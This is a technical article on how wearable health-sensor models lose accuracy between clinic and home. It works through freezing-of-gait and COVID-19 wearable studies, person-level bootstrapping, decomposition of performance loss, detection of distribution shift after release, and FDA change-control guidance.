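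When people wear two devices at once, the devices can be compared on the same person, moment and labels. *A multi-level annotated sensor dataset of gait freezing manifestations and severity* reports freezing detection from sensors at several sites on the body. In six held-out people, AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92 at the ankles, 0.77 at the lower back and 0.64 at the wrist. Differences this large can arise within the laboratory. But a comparison of devices holds only for the conditions in which they were tested. In the hypothetical example, a comparison in the clinic would show a loss of 2 points from the wearable, although the loss at home is 8.

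A crossed study can fill its eight cells with only four sets of recordings if clinic patients and home users each wear both devices at once, first under supervision and then at home. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a cohort, so the cohort effect will include every difference between the two groups, recorded or not. Argent and colleagues' test of home exercises was a partial version of this design. It included two groups at home, which helps isolate the cohort effect, but neither group also exercised in the clinic.

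### Two datasets: the freezing-of-gait study

Lin and Grewal (2026), in *Deep Learning for Freezing of Gait Detection*, report a large gap between laboratory and home performance for a neural network they trained to detect freezing in two-second windows of movement data. F1 was 0.9999 on DAPHNET, a public laboratory dataset, and 0.55 on a dataset they describe as daily living.

They call this cross-dataset validation, but no model moved from one dataset to the other. They trained and tested one network within the laboratory data and another within the home data, holding out one person at a time. The comparison therefore shows that one dataset was harder than the other, which could be true for many reasons:

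| | Laboratory | "Daily living" |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10 | 25 of 35 |
| Sensors used | Accelerometers on ankle and thigh | Accelerometer and gyroscope on lower back |
| Source of labels | Video | Experts' review of the sensor data |
| Windows with freezing | 59.8% | 17.9% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.9999 | 0.55 |

The event rate alone has a big effect on F1. A detector that flagged every window would score 0.75 on the laboratory data and 0.30 on the home data. Lin and Grewal report an average sensitivity of 67% on the home data, and their averages imply a specificity of roughly 80%. If both stayed the same but freezing were as common as in the laboratory, F1 would rise by about 0.2, nearly half the gap.

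AUROC doesn't depend on the event rate in this way, but it does depend on where people wear the sensor. The home AUROC of 0.77 matches the lower-back AUROC in the dataset with several sensors. This could be a coincidence, since the people and models differed, but the sensor site might explain much of the difference in AUROC.

Lin and Grewal acknowledge these differences and present the result as a "deployment gap" that combines every cause. They say that separating the causes would require datasets matched on all but one factor. Their description is fair, but a developer cannot tell from a combined gap whether to change the sensor, the labels or the training data.

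Two of the headline numbers are also misleading. F1 was 45% lower than the laboratory score, not 83% lower as the discussion says. The 83%, which the abstract gives as the gap in F1, comes from dividing the difference by the lower score. The "1299-fold increase in variance" is a ratio of standard deviations, not variances. It is so large because the laboratory scores were all almost perfect and so hardly varied.

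The laboratory score is hard to believe. An F1 of 0.9999 means about two wrong windows out of 14,958. But Lin and Grewal report that the video labels are precise only to within half a second, so many windows at the start or end of an episode should be ambiguous. The freezing rate of 59.8% is also far above the 15 to 25% of walking time that they give as typical. These oddities may be signs of a problem in how they prepared the laboratory data, but the article doesn't contain enough detail to identify one.

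The best entries in the contest that Salomon and colleagues organised scored much lower. The 1,379 teams had to detect freezing with a single lower-back sensor, and the top five models had F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.81 on filmed tests. These scores may be slightly too high, since five of the 14 people in the final test set also appeared in the training data. The contest's daily-living recordings had no labels, so nobody could measure accuracy on them, although Lin and Grewal cite the contest as evidence that winning models struggled in daily life.

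The source of the home data is also unclear. Lin and Grewal cite them only as a dataset on Figshare, a public repository, and link to Figshare's home page. Figshare does hold recordings of 35 people with Parkinson's disease, which Boari (2021) posted as *A public dataset of video, acceleration, angular velocity, and clinical scales*. In *A Public Data Set of Videos, Inertial Measurement Unit, and Clinical Scales*, De Souza, Miao and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected these recordings.

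| | Lin and Grewal's home data | Public Figshare dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35 | 35 |
| Sensor | One accelerometer and gyroscope, 128 Hz | One accelerometer and gyroscope, 128 Hz |
| Total freezing | About 1,540 seconds | 1,611 seconds |
| Sensor site | Lower back | Shin |
| Activity | Daily activities at home | Turning in place for two minutes at a university |
| Source of labels | Experts' review of the sensor data | Specialists' review of video |

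The first figure for total freezing is an estimate from the number of windows, each of which adds one new second. Three rows match closely and three conflict, so the published descriptions don't establish whether the datasets are the same. The windows cover about 2.4 hours in total, or four minutes per person, which adds to the doubt because it is very little for people going about their day. If the data came from the turning task, both F1 scores would be laboratory results. Until Lin and Grewal identify the dataset, 0.55 is weak evidence about accuracy at home.

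One comparison in the study is better controlled because it uses the same 25 people throughout. Changing the weighting of training examples and the stopping point for training raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.55, while AUROC went from 0.78 to 0.77. So F1 can change by 0.18 even when the model's ability to rank windows hardly changes.

### When the starting figure is too high

An evaluation can overstate a model's accuracy even before the model moves to a new setting. *Dear Watch, Should I Get a COVID-19 Test?* (Nestor, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to detect COVID-19 with consumer wearables, used data from 32,198 people with flu-like illness, 204 of whom reported a positive COVID-19 test. AUROC was 0.73 with a randomly chosen test set and the week of the year among the inputs, but averaged 0.55 in a simulation of real deployment.

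The sensors and the setting were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the test design. Infections come in waves. A random split puts data from the same weeks into both the training and the test set, so a model can learn which weeks had many infections. Suppose 1% of person-days are positive in one week and 10% in another. A model that used only the week to make predictions would have an AUROC of 0.72 across the two weeks, but 0.5 within either week. A deployed model makes predictions for the current week, and it can't learn that week's infection rate from its training data.

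The later journal version, *Machine learning COVID-19 detection from wearables* (2023), separates the effects. Each week, the researchers retrained their model on all the data collected so far from one group of participants, then tested it on other participants' data from the next seven days. AUROC was 0.057 lower than on a random test set from the training period, though the gap varied widely (standard deviation 0.311). When the model used the week of the year as an input, the gap was 0.302.

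Selecting easier cases raised the score too. The wearable model had an AUROC of 0.51 on all days and participants, 0.57 on infected participants only, and 0.65 when the researchers scored only the first days of symptoms. They require a study to rule out such selection, test on data from later than the training data, and show that its model can tell COVID-19 from similar illnesses. By their assessment, *Detection of COVID-19 using multimodal data from a wearable device* (2022) met none of these requirements. Its AUROC of 0.819 came from a model trained on 73 cases selected from 704 reported by participants. If that figure were compared with a later field result, part of the apparent loss would come from the original test rather than from deployment.

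Older activity-recognition results were inflated because the same people appeared in both training and test data, and this overlap is common elsewhere too. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, found that only eight of the studies it covered (22%) reported keeping each patient's samples together when splitting the data. *From Biosignals to Bedside* recommends splitting wearable data by person by default, with clear rules to keep highly correlated windows from appearing in both sets.

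### Margins of error: resample people, not windows

Correlated windows also make results look more precise than they are. Two windows from one person resemble each other more than windows from two people, so thousands of windows from 25 people contain far less information than the count suggests. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples people:

1. Draw people at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some people will appear more than once and others not at all.
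2. Keep all the recordings of each person drawn, from both settings if the study has both.
3. Calculate the accuracy, or the loss between settings, in this sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In the freezing study, accuracy on the home data averaged 76%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between people. With 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 70 to 82%. Treating all 8,624 windows as independent would give 75 to 77%, which is far too narrow. F1 also varied widely between people, from 0.08 to 0.98.

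Testing the same people in both settings gives a more precise estimate of the accuracy lost than testing different people in each. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 14 points across people in each setting, and a person's accuracy in the clinic and at home has a correlation of 0.6. With 25 people tested in both settings, the standard error of the loss is 2.5 points. With 25 people in the clinic and a different 25 at home, it is 4.0 points, and reaching the paired study's precision would take about 63 people in each group.

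### Calibration and false alarms per day

A study that reports only AUROC can miss a serious loss of accuracy. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Its AUROC in Britain and Ireland stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 from 2001 to 2011, with no steady decline. Over the same period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgery had become safer and the patients had changed, so the model went from overestimating risk by about a third to overestimating it nearly threefold.

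Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that measuring calibration takes at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Home studies often have fewer. Even 200 seizures would not be enough if they came from three patients, because they would show how well calibrated the model is for only those three people.

As with fall detectors, specificity is a poor guide to how often a model that runs all day will raise false alarms. With a new window every second and a specificity of roughly 80%, the home freezing model wrongly flags about 700 windows in an hour of normal walking. The number of alarms the wearer would receive depends on how the software merges neighbouring windows, which Lin and Grewal didn't test.

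False alarms also accumulate when a model runs every day. If its daily specificity is 99% and its errors are independent, the chance that a healthy person gets through 90 days without a false alarm is 0.99^90, or about 40%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in certain people, so studies need to count them over the whole period instead of calculating them from a daily rate.

The COVID-RED trial did count them. Zwiers, Brakenhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Remote early detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a wearable-based algorithm*, randomised 17,825 people in the Netherlands to the order in which they received two kinds of alert. One kind used data from a bracelet together with reported symptoms, and the other used symptoms alone. The main analysis of the bracelet alerts covered 1,920 people over three months:

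| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| At least one alert | 128 | 1,777 |
| No alert | 1 | 14 |

Sensitivity was 99%, but specificity was 0.8%. Among people who received an alert, 6.7% were infected, the same proportion as in the whole group, so whether someone received an alert during the three months did not help identify who was infected. The developers had set a low threshold to catch infections without symptoms.

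The trial also reported that bracelet alerts came a median of seven days before a positive test, compared with zero days for symptoms alone, but Zwiers and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false alarms contributed to the early warnings. In a small analysis of single days, the bracelet model raised an alert on 50 to 62% of days without infection. Random alerts at that rate would also start about six or seven days before the test, in a window that went back only seven days.

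### Splitting the loss into two causes

Once a study has trustworthy errors from both settings, it can ask how much of the loss comes from different inputs and how much from a different outcome for the same inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, provide a method. Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of clinic and home data with input x, and let C(x) and H(x) be the model's average error at that input in the clinic and at home. Then:

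clinic error = Σ p(x) C(x)

home error = Σ q(x) H(x)

A simple approach would change one thing at a time, first replacing p with q and then C with H. But the answer depends on the order. It can also require the clinic error for an input that never occurs in the clinic, such as climbing stairs. Cai and colleagues instead compare C and H on a shared distribution, s(x), which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places:

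s(x) is proportional to p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Adding and subtracting Σ s(x) C(x) and Σ s(x) H(x) splits the loss into three parts that sum to the total:

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, clinic to shared | Σ s(x) C(x) − Σ p(x) C(x) | Inputs that were already hard in the clinic become more common |
| Outcome given inputs | Σ s(x) H(x) − Σ s(x) C(x) | The model makes more errors on the same inputs |
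| Inputs, shared to home | Σ q(x) H(x) − Σ s(x) H(x) | The model makes more errors on inputs that were rare in the clinic |

Take a model whose only relevant input is whether the wearer is resting or active:

| | Clinic share | Home share | Clinic error | Home error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting | 90% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Active | 10% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The clinic error is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12, and the home error is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.325. For the shared distribution, resting gets 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.225 and active gets 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.0875. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.72 and 0.28. With these weights, the average of the clinic errors is 0.156 and the average of the home errors is 0.220. The three parts are therefore:

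- 0.156 − 0.120 = 0.036 from inputs, clinic to shared
- 0.220 − 0.156 = 0.064 from the outcome given inputs
- 0.325 − 0.220 = 0.105 from inputs, shared to home

Changed inputs account for 0.141 of the 0.205 loss (69%), and the changed outcome accounts for the other 31%. The choice of shared distribution is a convention, but it makes little difference here. An alternative in the paper, based on the smaller of p(x) and q(x), gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and splits the loss into 0.030, 0.0625 and 0.1125, with the 0.0625 due to the outcome. Changing the inputs and the outcome one at a time is less stable, because it attributes 0.055 or 0.085 to the outcome depending on which is changed first.

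Real inputs have too many values to tabulate, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell clinic inputs from home inputs. They then weight each recording by the probability that it came from the other place. In the example, with equal amounts of data from each place, a resting recording has a 25% chance of coming from home and an active one has an 87.5% chance. Multiplying the clinic shares of resting and active recordings by these probabilities gives 0.225 and 0.0875 again.

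They tested the method on shifts with known causes. In one test, a model predicted whether people had a job from census data that left out education. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. When they trained a new model that included education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

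The method needs outcomes from home, and it applies to errors that average over recordings, so it can't directly split a change in AUROC or F1. In the resting and active example, the second part of the split includes anything that raises the error within each activity, such as a noisier sensor, sicker patients or unreliable labels. Kasl and colleagues attribute losses between illness datasets to concept shift, but that also leaves open which of these causes is responsible. If the sensor changes, a reading of 70 may not mean the same thing on both devices. One solution, which the method allows, is to use a coarser description that both devices measure equally well, such as the activity itself. The sensor's effect then falls into the second part, and only a comparison of devices worn at the same time can separate it from the rest.

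### Does one successful external validation settle the matter?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no single external validation can be the decisive test of a model, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. One of their examples is a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 in hospital, tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new cohort, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, which is ideally 1, ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so calibration varied widely between cohorts, as it did for the brain-haemorrhage model.

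A single validation result is hard to interpret. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external validation, but about a third of the fall occurred because the patients in the validation data were more alike. A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner. The model could still have matched its original score at a second hospital that assigned patients to scanners in the same way.

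*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each site would test the model on its own data before using it and regularly afterwards. The first test could run in "silent mode", where staff don't see the model's predictions and researchers later compare them with what happened. The paper's main example is a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64.

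One argument for relying on a good result from a similar population is that a site without its own data has nothing better. Youssef and colleagues respond that no validated measure of similarity exists, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still differ in equipment and routines. Their first point seems too strong, since a membership model can at least show when two samples clearly differ. The second is more persuasive, because such a model uses only recorded variables, which may not include equipment or routines.

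External validation is still informative, even though it can't prove that a model will work at the next site. A poor result can stop a bad model before it reaches patients. Van Calster and colleagues want more validation studies, and write that good results varying little across dozens of different sites would be "important and reassuring". They also recommend a local study before a site adopts a model, so in practice the two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

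For wearables, a lack of external validation is a bigger problem than overconfidence in it. *Wearable Technology and Machine Learning for Prediction of Performance-Based and Patient-Reported Outcome* (Milbourn, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies that used free-living data to predict how patients feel or function. Sixteen tested their models only on people from the same recruitment pool, and two used an independent dataset.

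Recurring local validation is also harder to arrange at home. A hospital records many outcomes as part of its routine work, so running a model in silent mode takes little extra work. At home, somebody has to fit a reference device, review video or arrange a test, and each household has its own routines. Repeating these measurements at intervals in a small random sample of users, including people who rarely wear the device, would be more realistic.

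## Detecting shift after release, when outcomes are unknown

After release, a developer receives plenty of sensor data from people's homes but few outcomes. A seizure may go unreported, and nobody can score a prediction about the next year until the year is over. Without outcomes, developers can't calculate accuracy or work out how much each cause contributed to a drop in it. They can still detect changes in the model's inputs, outputs and confidence, but judging whether the model has become less accurate requires assumptions that the same data can't confirm.

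### Comparing new data with old

A developer can detect some faults without a statistical test. *From Biosignals to Bedside* recommends watching for problems such as missing channels, dropped wireless connections and late data, which a developer can count every day.

Subtler changes require comparing distributions. For a single input, one option is the Wasserstein distance, which *EmoPhone* used to compare its recruitment waves. With two samples of equal size, a developer can calculate it by sorting each sample, pairing the values in order and averaging the absolute differences. If five resting heart rates from the clinic are 58, 62, 65, 70 and 75, and five from homes are 60, 66, 70, 77 and 82, the differences are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 7, so the distance is 5 beats per minute.

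Two samples always differ a little by chance. A permutation test estimates how much by pooling the samples, splitting the pool at random many times and recalculating the distance between the two parts each time. If 1% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.01.

Testing one input at a time can miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other. Suppose a clock error pairs each heart rate with the movement from ten minutes earlier. The distributions of heart rate and movement stay the same, but running no longer goes with a fast pulse. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole recordings. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical recordings and approaches 0 as they become more different:

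MMD² = average similarity within old data + average similarity within new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new data

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. It would be close to 0 if both samples came from the same distribution. The choice of similarity score affects which changes the test can detect.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones. This resembles Debray and colleagues' membership model but leaves out the outcome. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time on a held-out set with equal numbers of old and new recordings. With 1,000 independent held-out recordings, an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

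*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) compared three kinds of test on 130,486 retinal images from multiple hospitals. The model tested, which detects diabetic eye disease, had a sensitivity between 0.50 and 0.79 depending on the patient's ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could change its overall performance. A search for unusual individual images would miss such a change, because every image could have come from the original data.

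The classifier test worked best overall. After training on 1,000 images, it detected a simulated change in image quality in 14% of trials with 10 test images, 81% with 100 and 100% with 500. A change in the proportion of men and women was much harder to detect. The detection rate was 79% even with 30,000 training images and 500 test images.

### Watching outputs and confidence

The simplest output to monitor is the share of people the model flags. Under a pure prevalence shift, this share also gives an estimate of the new disease rate:

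prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the earlier example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flagged 11.6% of home users. The formula gives (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 2%, which is the correct prevalence. But if specificity at home were 92%, the model would flag only 9.6% of users, and the formula, still assuming 90%, would give a negative prevalence. When a disease is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can make the estimate useless.

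Developers can also estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If the probabilities are calibrated, average confidence equals accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reports that average confidence tends to exceed accuracy on new data, and tests an alternative estimate based on the change in average confidence between the old and new data.

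Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a third method, average thresholded confidence. It has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source data that it wasn't trained on.
2. Find the confidence threshold that the same share of these recordings exceeds.
3. Count the share of unlabelled target recordings above that threshold, and use it as the estimate of accuracy.

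Suppose a model is 90% accurate in the clinic, where its confidence averages 94% and exceeds 0.70 on 90% of recordings. At home, its confidence averages 88% and exceeds 0.70 on 78% of recordings.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy at home |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 88% | 88% |
| Change in confidence | 90% − (94% − 88%) | 84% |
| Thresholded confidence | Share above 0.70 | 78% |

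Nothing in the unlabelled data shows which estimate is right. On standard image and language benchmarks, the thresholded method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, but these benchmarks included no wearable data.

Each method therefore needs an assumption before its result can count as evidence about accuracy:

| What the developer monitors | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Distance between inputs (Wasserstein or MMD) | The model makes more errors on the inputs that have become more common |
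| Classifier for old and new data | The same, and there are enough data to train the classifier |
| Distribution of outputs | A change in outputs reflects more errors, not a real change in the patients' risk |
| Confidence | Confidence has the same relationship to accuracy at home as in the clinic |

### Why inputs alone can't reveal accuracy

Suppose a model flags 20% of people in each of two populations whose inputs have exactly the same distribution. In the first, 80% of flagged people and 5% of the others have the disease. In the second, the figures are 40% and 15%. Prevalence is 20% in both, but the model is 92% accurate in the first and 76% in the second. Any test that uses only inputs has the same chance of raising an alarm in either population. Adding the model's outputs and confidence to the test doesn't help, because the model calculates both from the inputs.

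Even when the inputs do change, the same change can accompany a rise or a fall in accuracy. For example, a model might flag every high reading. In the clinic, half the patients have the disease, and readings are high in 90% of patients with it and 30% of those without it. So 60% of readings are high, and the model is 80% accurate. At home, only 42% of readings are high, but that drop alone doesn't show whether the model has become more or less accurate.

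| Assumption about the shift | What stays the same | Accuracy at home |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75% of people with a high reading and 12.5% of the others have the disease | 82% |
| Prevalence shift | Readings are high in 90% of cases and 30% of non-cases | 74% |

Garg and colleagues prove that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine how outcomes depend on inputs in those data. Therefore, no method can work for every kind of shift.

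### Large shifts that do little harm

A test can also correctly detect a change that makes no difference to the model's outputs. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into 1,024 numbers, from which its final layer calculates the outputs. The researchers changed these numbers only in ways that don't affect the final layer's results, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. An MMD test on a summary of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

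They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise. The test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on outputs in 52%. The best signal for predicting harm depended on how they measured harm. The change in average predicted probability best predicted the increase in Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. MMD on the internal numbers best predicted the loss of AUROC, for which the change in average predicted probability did worse than assuming an average loss.

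Both models had an AUROC below the researchers' minimum of 0.75, but two stronger models gave the same result for changes that don't affect the final layer's output. All the shifts were simulated, so the alarm rates may differ for real changes in hospital equipment.

Harmless shifts also occur in real data. In four datasets from *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, accuracy fell by less than the paper's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points. One of them concerns hospital readmission of people with diabetes. Standard shift detectors still separated old from new data on all four, with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

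Measuring disagreement between models can reduce such alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that can generate many slightly different versions of itself. The method records how often the most different version disagrees with the main model on source data. It then repeats this on new data and raises an alarm if disagreement is unusually high. It doesn't need the training data after release, which would suit a watch or phone.

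One test of the method used hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the method raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was less accurate on older patients, and the method detected the change. The method was less reliable with small samples. On heart-disease data from different hospitals, it detected a known loss of accuracy 69% of the time in samples of 50 patients, compared with 98% for a classifier test. Its detection rate also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

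### Evidence from hospital records

*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes in inputs accompany changes in accuracy. The data, from the public MIMIC-IV database, covered 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. During this period the hospital switched to a new version of the international codes for diagnoses and procedures. The researchers trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested every model on all 12 years.

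The years were grouped twice, first by the similarity of their data and then by how the models performed. In the main example, grouping by data gave 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, while grouping by the models' sensitivity gave 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two groupings agree on 11 of the 12 years, with a reported p-value of 0.02. Models generally did better when the training and test years were both before or both after the switch.

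That p-value treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years tend to be alike. If each grouping split the period at a random point, the two splits would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The admission dates are also accurate only to within a year. The study is good evidence that one large coding change affected both the data and the models, but it doesn't establish that the method would give early warning of other changes.

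In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model's outputs instead. The model predicted death within two weeks, and their data covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Using MMD, they detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two hospitals upgraded a third test. They found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Whether a test detects a temporary change can therefore depend on the length of the window.

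Outcomes confirmed that the detected shifts reduced accuracy overall or in some groups of patients. But the paper reports that updating the model after alarms raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. That gain seems too large, because if the updated model had scored 0.87, the original model's result for infectious diseases, the model without updates would have scored 0.43, worse than chance.

### Evidence from home glucose sensors

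In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) used about six months of data from each of 225 adults with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors at home. Their model predicts whether blood glucose will fall below 70 mg/dL within the next hour. On held-out patients, it had an AUROC of 0.946, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%.

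The researchers measured input shift by Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the model's 29 inputs. The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The first three rows below use real differences in behaviour, and the last two use simulated sensor errors.

| Change | Divergence | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose varies widely | 0.042 | Sensitivity rose and AUROC barely changed |
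| Glucose is usually high | 0.009 | Sensitivity fell, although AUROC rose |
| Sensor worn for 10–20% of the past week | 0.053 | No clear loss |
| Every reading is 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | Sensitivity fell, with no notable drop in AUROC |
| Random noise of 5% | 0.144 | AUROC and specificity fell |

The size of the shift predicted harm poorly. The smallest divergence in the table coincided with more missed episodes of low glucose, while two larger ones coincided with no clear harm. Sample size doesn't explain this mismatch. Divergence tends to be higher in smaller samples, but after the researchers corrected for this, wide variation had the largest divergence of the shifts in glucose behaviour and high glucose had the smallest.

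The 20 mg/dL offset is especially worrying because a person whose glucose is close to the danger level would appear safe. A developer who monitored only AUROC would miss this even if outcomes were known. The study used an older sensor and tested each change separately, but at home a sensor can fail at the same time as behaviour changes.

### False alarms and repeated readings

Suppose a company tests each of 1,000 users for a shift every day, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Even if nothing has changed, the test will produce about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If two sensors fail each day and the test catches both, only about 2 of every 12 alarms will be correct.

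Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% would reduce false alarms to one every 100 days. A permutation test would then need at least 99,999 random splits and would miss more small shifts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. These charts involve the same compromise between false alarms and delay.

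The company could run one daily test on all users together, but that test might miss a problem in a small group. *TRIAGE* warns that stable averages can hide deterioration in vulnerable groups. Testing ten groups separately would reveal more of these problems but produce about ten times as many false alarms as a single test at the same threshold.

Requiring an alarm on two consecutive days would cut the false alarms among 1,000 users from ten a day to one every ten days, but only if each user's false alarms were independent from day to day, and someone with a cold may have unusual readings all week.

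Repeated readings from one person also invalidate the tests themselves. Suppose the old and new samples each contain 200 readings from each of 50 people, with different people in the two samples. If any two readings from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 readings in a sample are only as informative about the average as:

10,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.3) = 165 independent readings

A test that treats all 10,000 as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of almost eight. Its false-positive rate would be about 80% instead of 5%, because ordinary differences between people would look like a shift.

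As with confidence intervals, tests for shift should keep each person's readings together. A permutation test should shuffle people between the two samples, not individual readings. If the same people appear in both periods, it should randomly swap old and new data within each person. A classifier trained to tell old data from new should be tested on people it hasn't seen, or it may score well just by recognising individuals.

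### Adding a few outcomes

A small number of outcomes can remove the need for assumptions about confidence. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing outcomes, then use real outcomes to correct its bias. In the simplest version:

estimated error = error on unlabelled data using guessed outcomes + (true error − error using guessed outcomes, both on labelled data)

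Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 8% on 2,000 unlabelled recordings. On 100 labelled recordings, they imply 9%, but the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (15% − 9%) = 14%. Better guesses make the estimate more precise, but even poor ones don't bias it.

The method raises an alarm when, with high confidence, the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than a chosen margin. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, no matter how long monitoring continues, so daily testing does not cause false alarms to build up.

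Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, not on medical data. The method assumes that the recordings in each round are independent and that the labelled ones are representative. At home, a developer could come closer to meeting these conditions by choosing users at random and treating each person as one observation, but people who agree to wear a reference device may still differ from those who refuse.

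### Withholding a prediction

Software can also check each recording and withhold a prediction if the recording seems unreliable. A signal-quality check might reject a recording with a flat trace, a missing channel or too much movement. A confidence check rejects recordings for which the model's confidence is low. Both checks can make the remaining predictions more accurate, but they leave some people without a prediction.

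Suppose 100 of a device's 1,000 users have a tremor, and each user makes one recording. If the quality check rejects 40% of the recordings from people with a tremor and 5% of everyone else's, 40 people with a tremor and 45 others get no result. People with a tremor are 10% of users but 47% of those who get no result.

Rejecting recordings can also make sensitivity look better than it is. If the software rejects recordings from 30 of 100 people with a disease and detects the disease in 63 of the other 70, its sensitivity is 90% among people who got an answer but 63% among all 100. Developers should report both figures, along with the share of recordings rejected in each group of users.

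Some checks reject usable data. In the smartwatch comparison that Stump and colleagues cite, cardiologists could interpret 95% of the strips that the software had classified as inconclusive. Rules about wear time may have a similar problem. Leung and colleagues trained their glucose model only on data from people who had worn the sensor for at least 80% of the previous week, but performance fell significantly only when wear time was below 10%. Withholding predictions below 80% would have left many people without a warning for little gain in accuracy.

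Confidence checks, by contrast, can miss a shift that makes the model wrongly confident. In the earlier example of a noisy sensor, the model predicted a 98% risk when the true risk was 88%. A check that rejected predictions below 95% confidence would have accepted this one.

Quality checks can also prevent the tests described above from detecting a shift. If a new watch strap causes more bad recordings and the software discards them, the accepted recordings may look the same as before. The share of recordings rejected is therefore worth monitoring too.

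### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, describing in advance how they intend to update a device's AI software. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024 and a further final version in August 2025. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application.

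The FDA has also requested public comment on practical ways for manufacturers to measure how AI devices perform in real-world use. According to Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, these included ways to detect changes in inputs and outputs. The FDA published the request on September 30, 2025, and accepted comments until December 1. The request doesn't impose any new duties.

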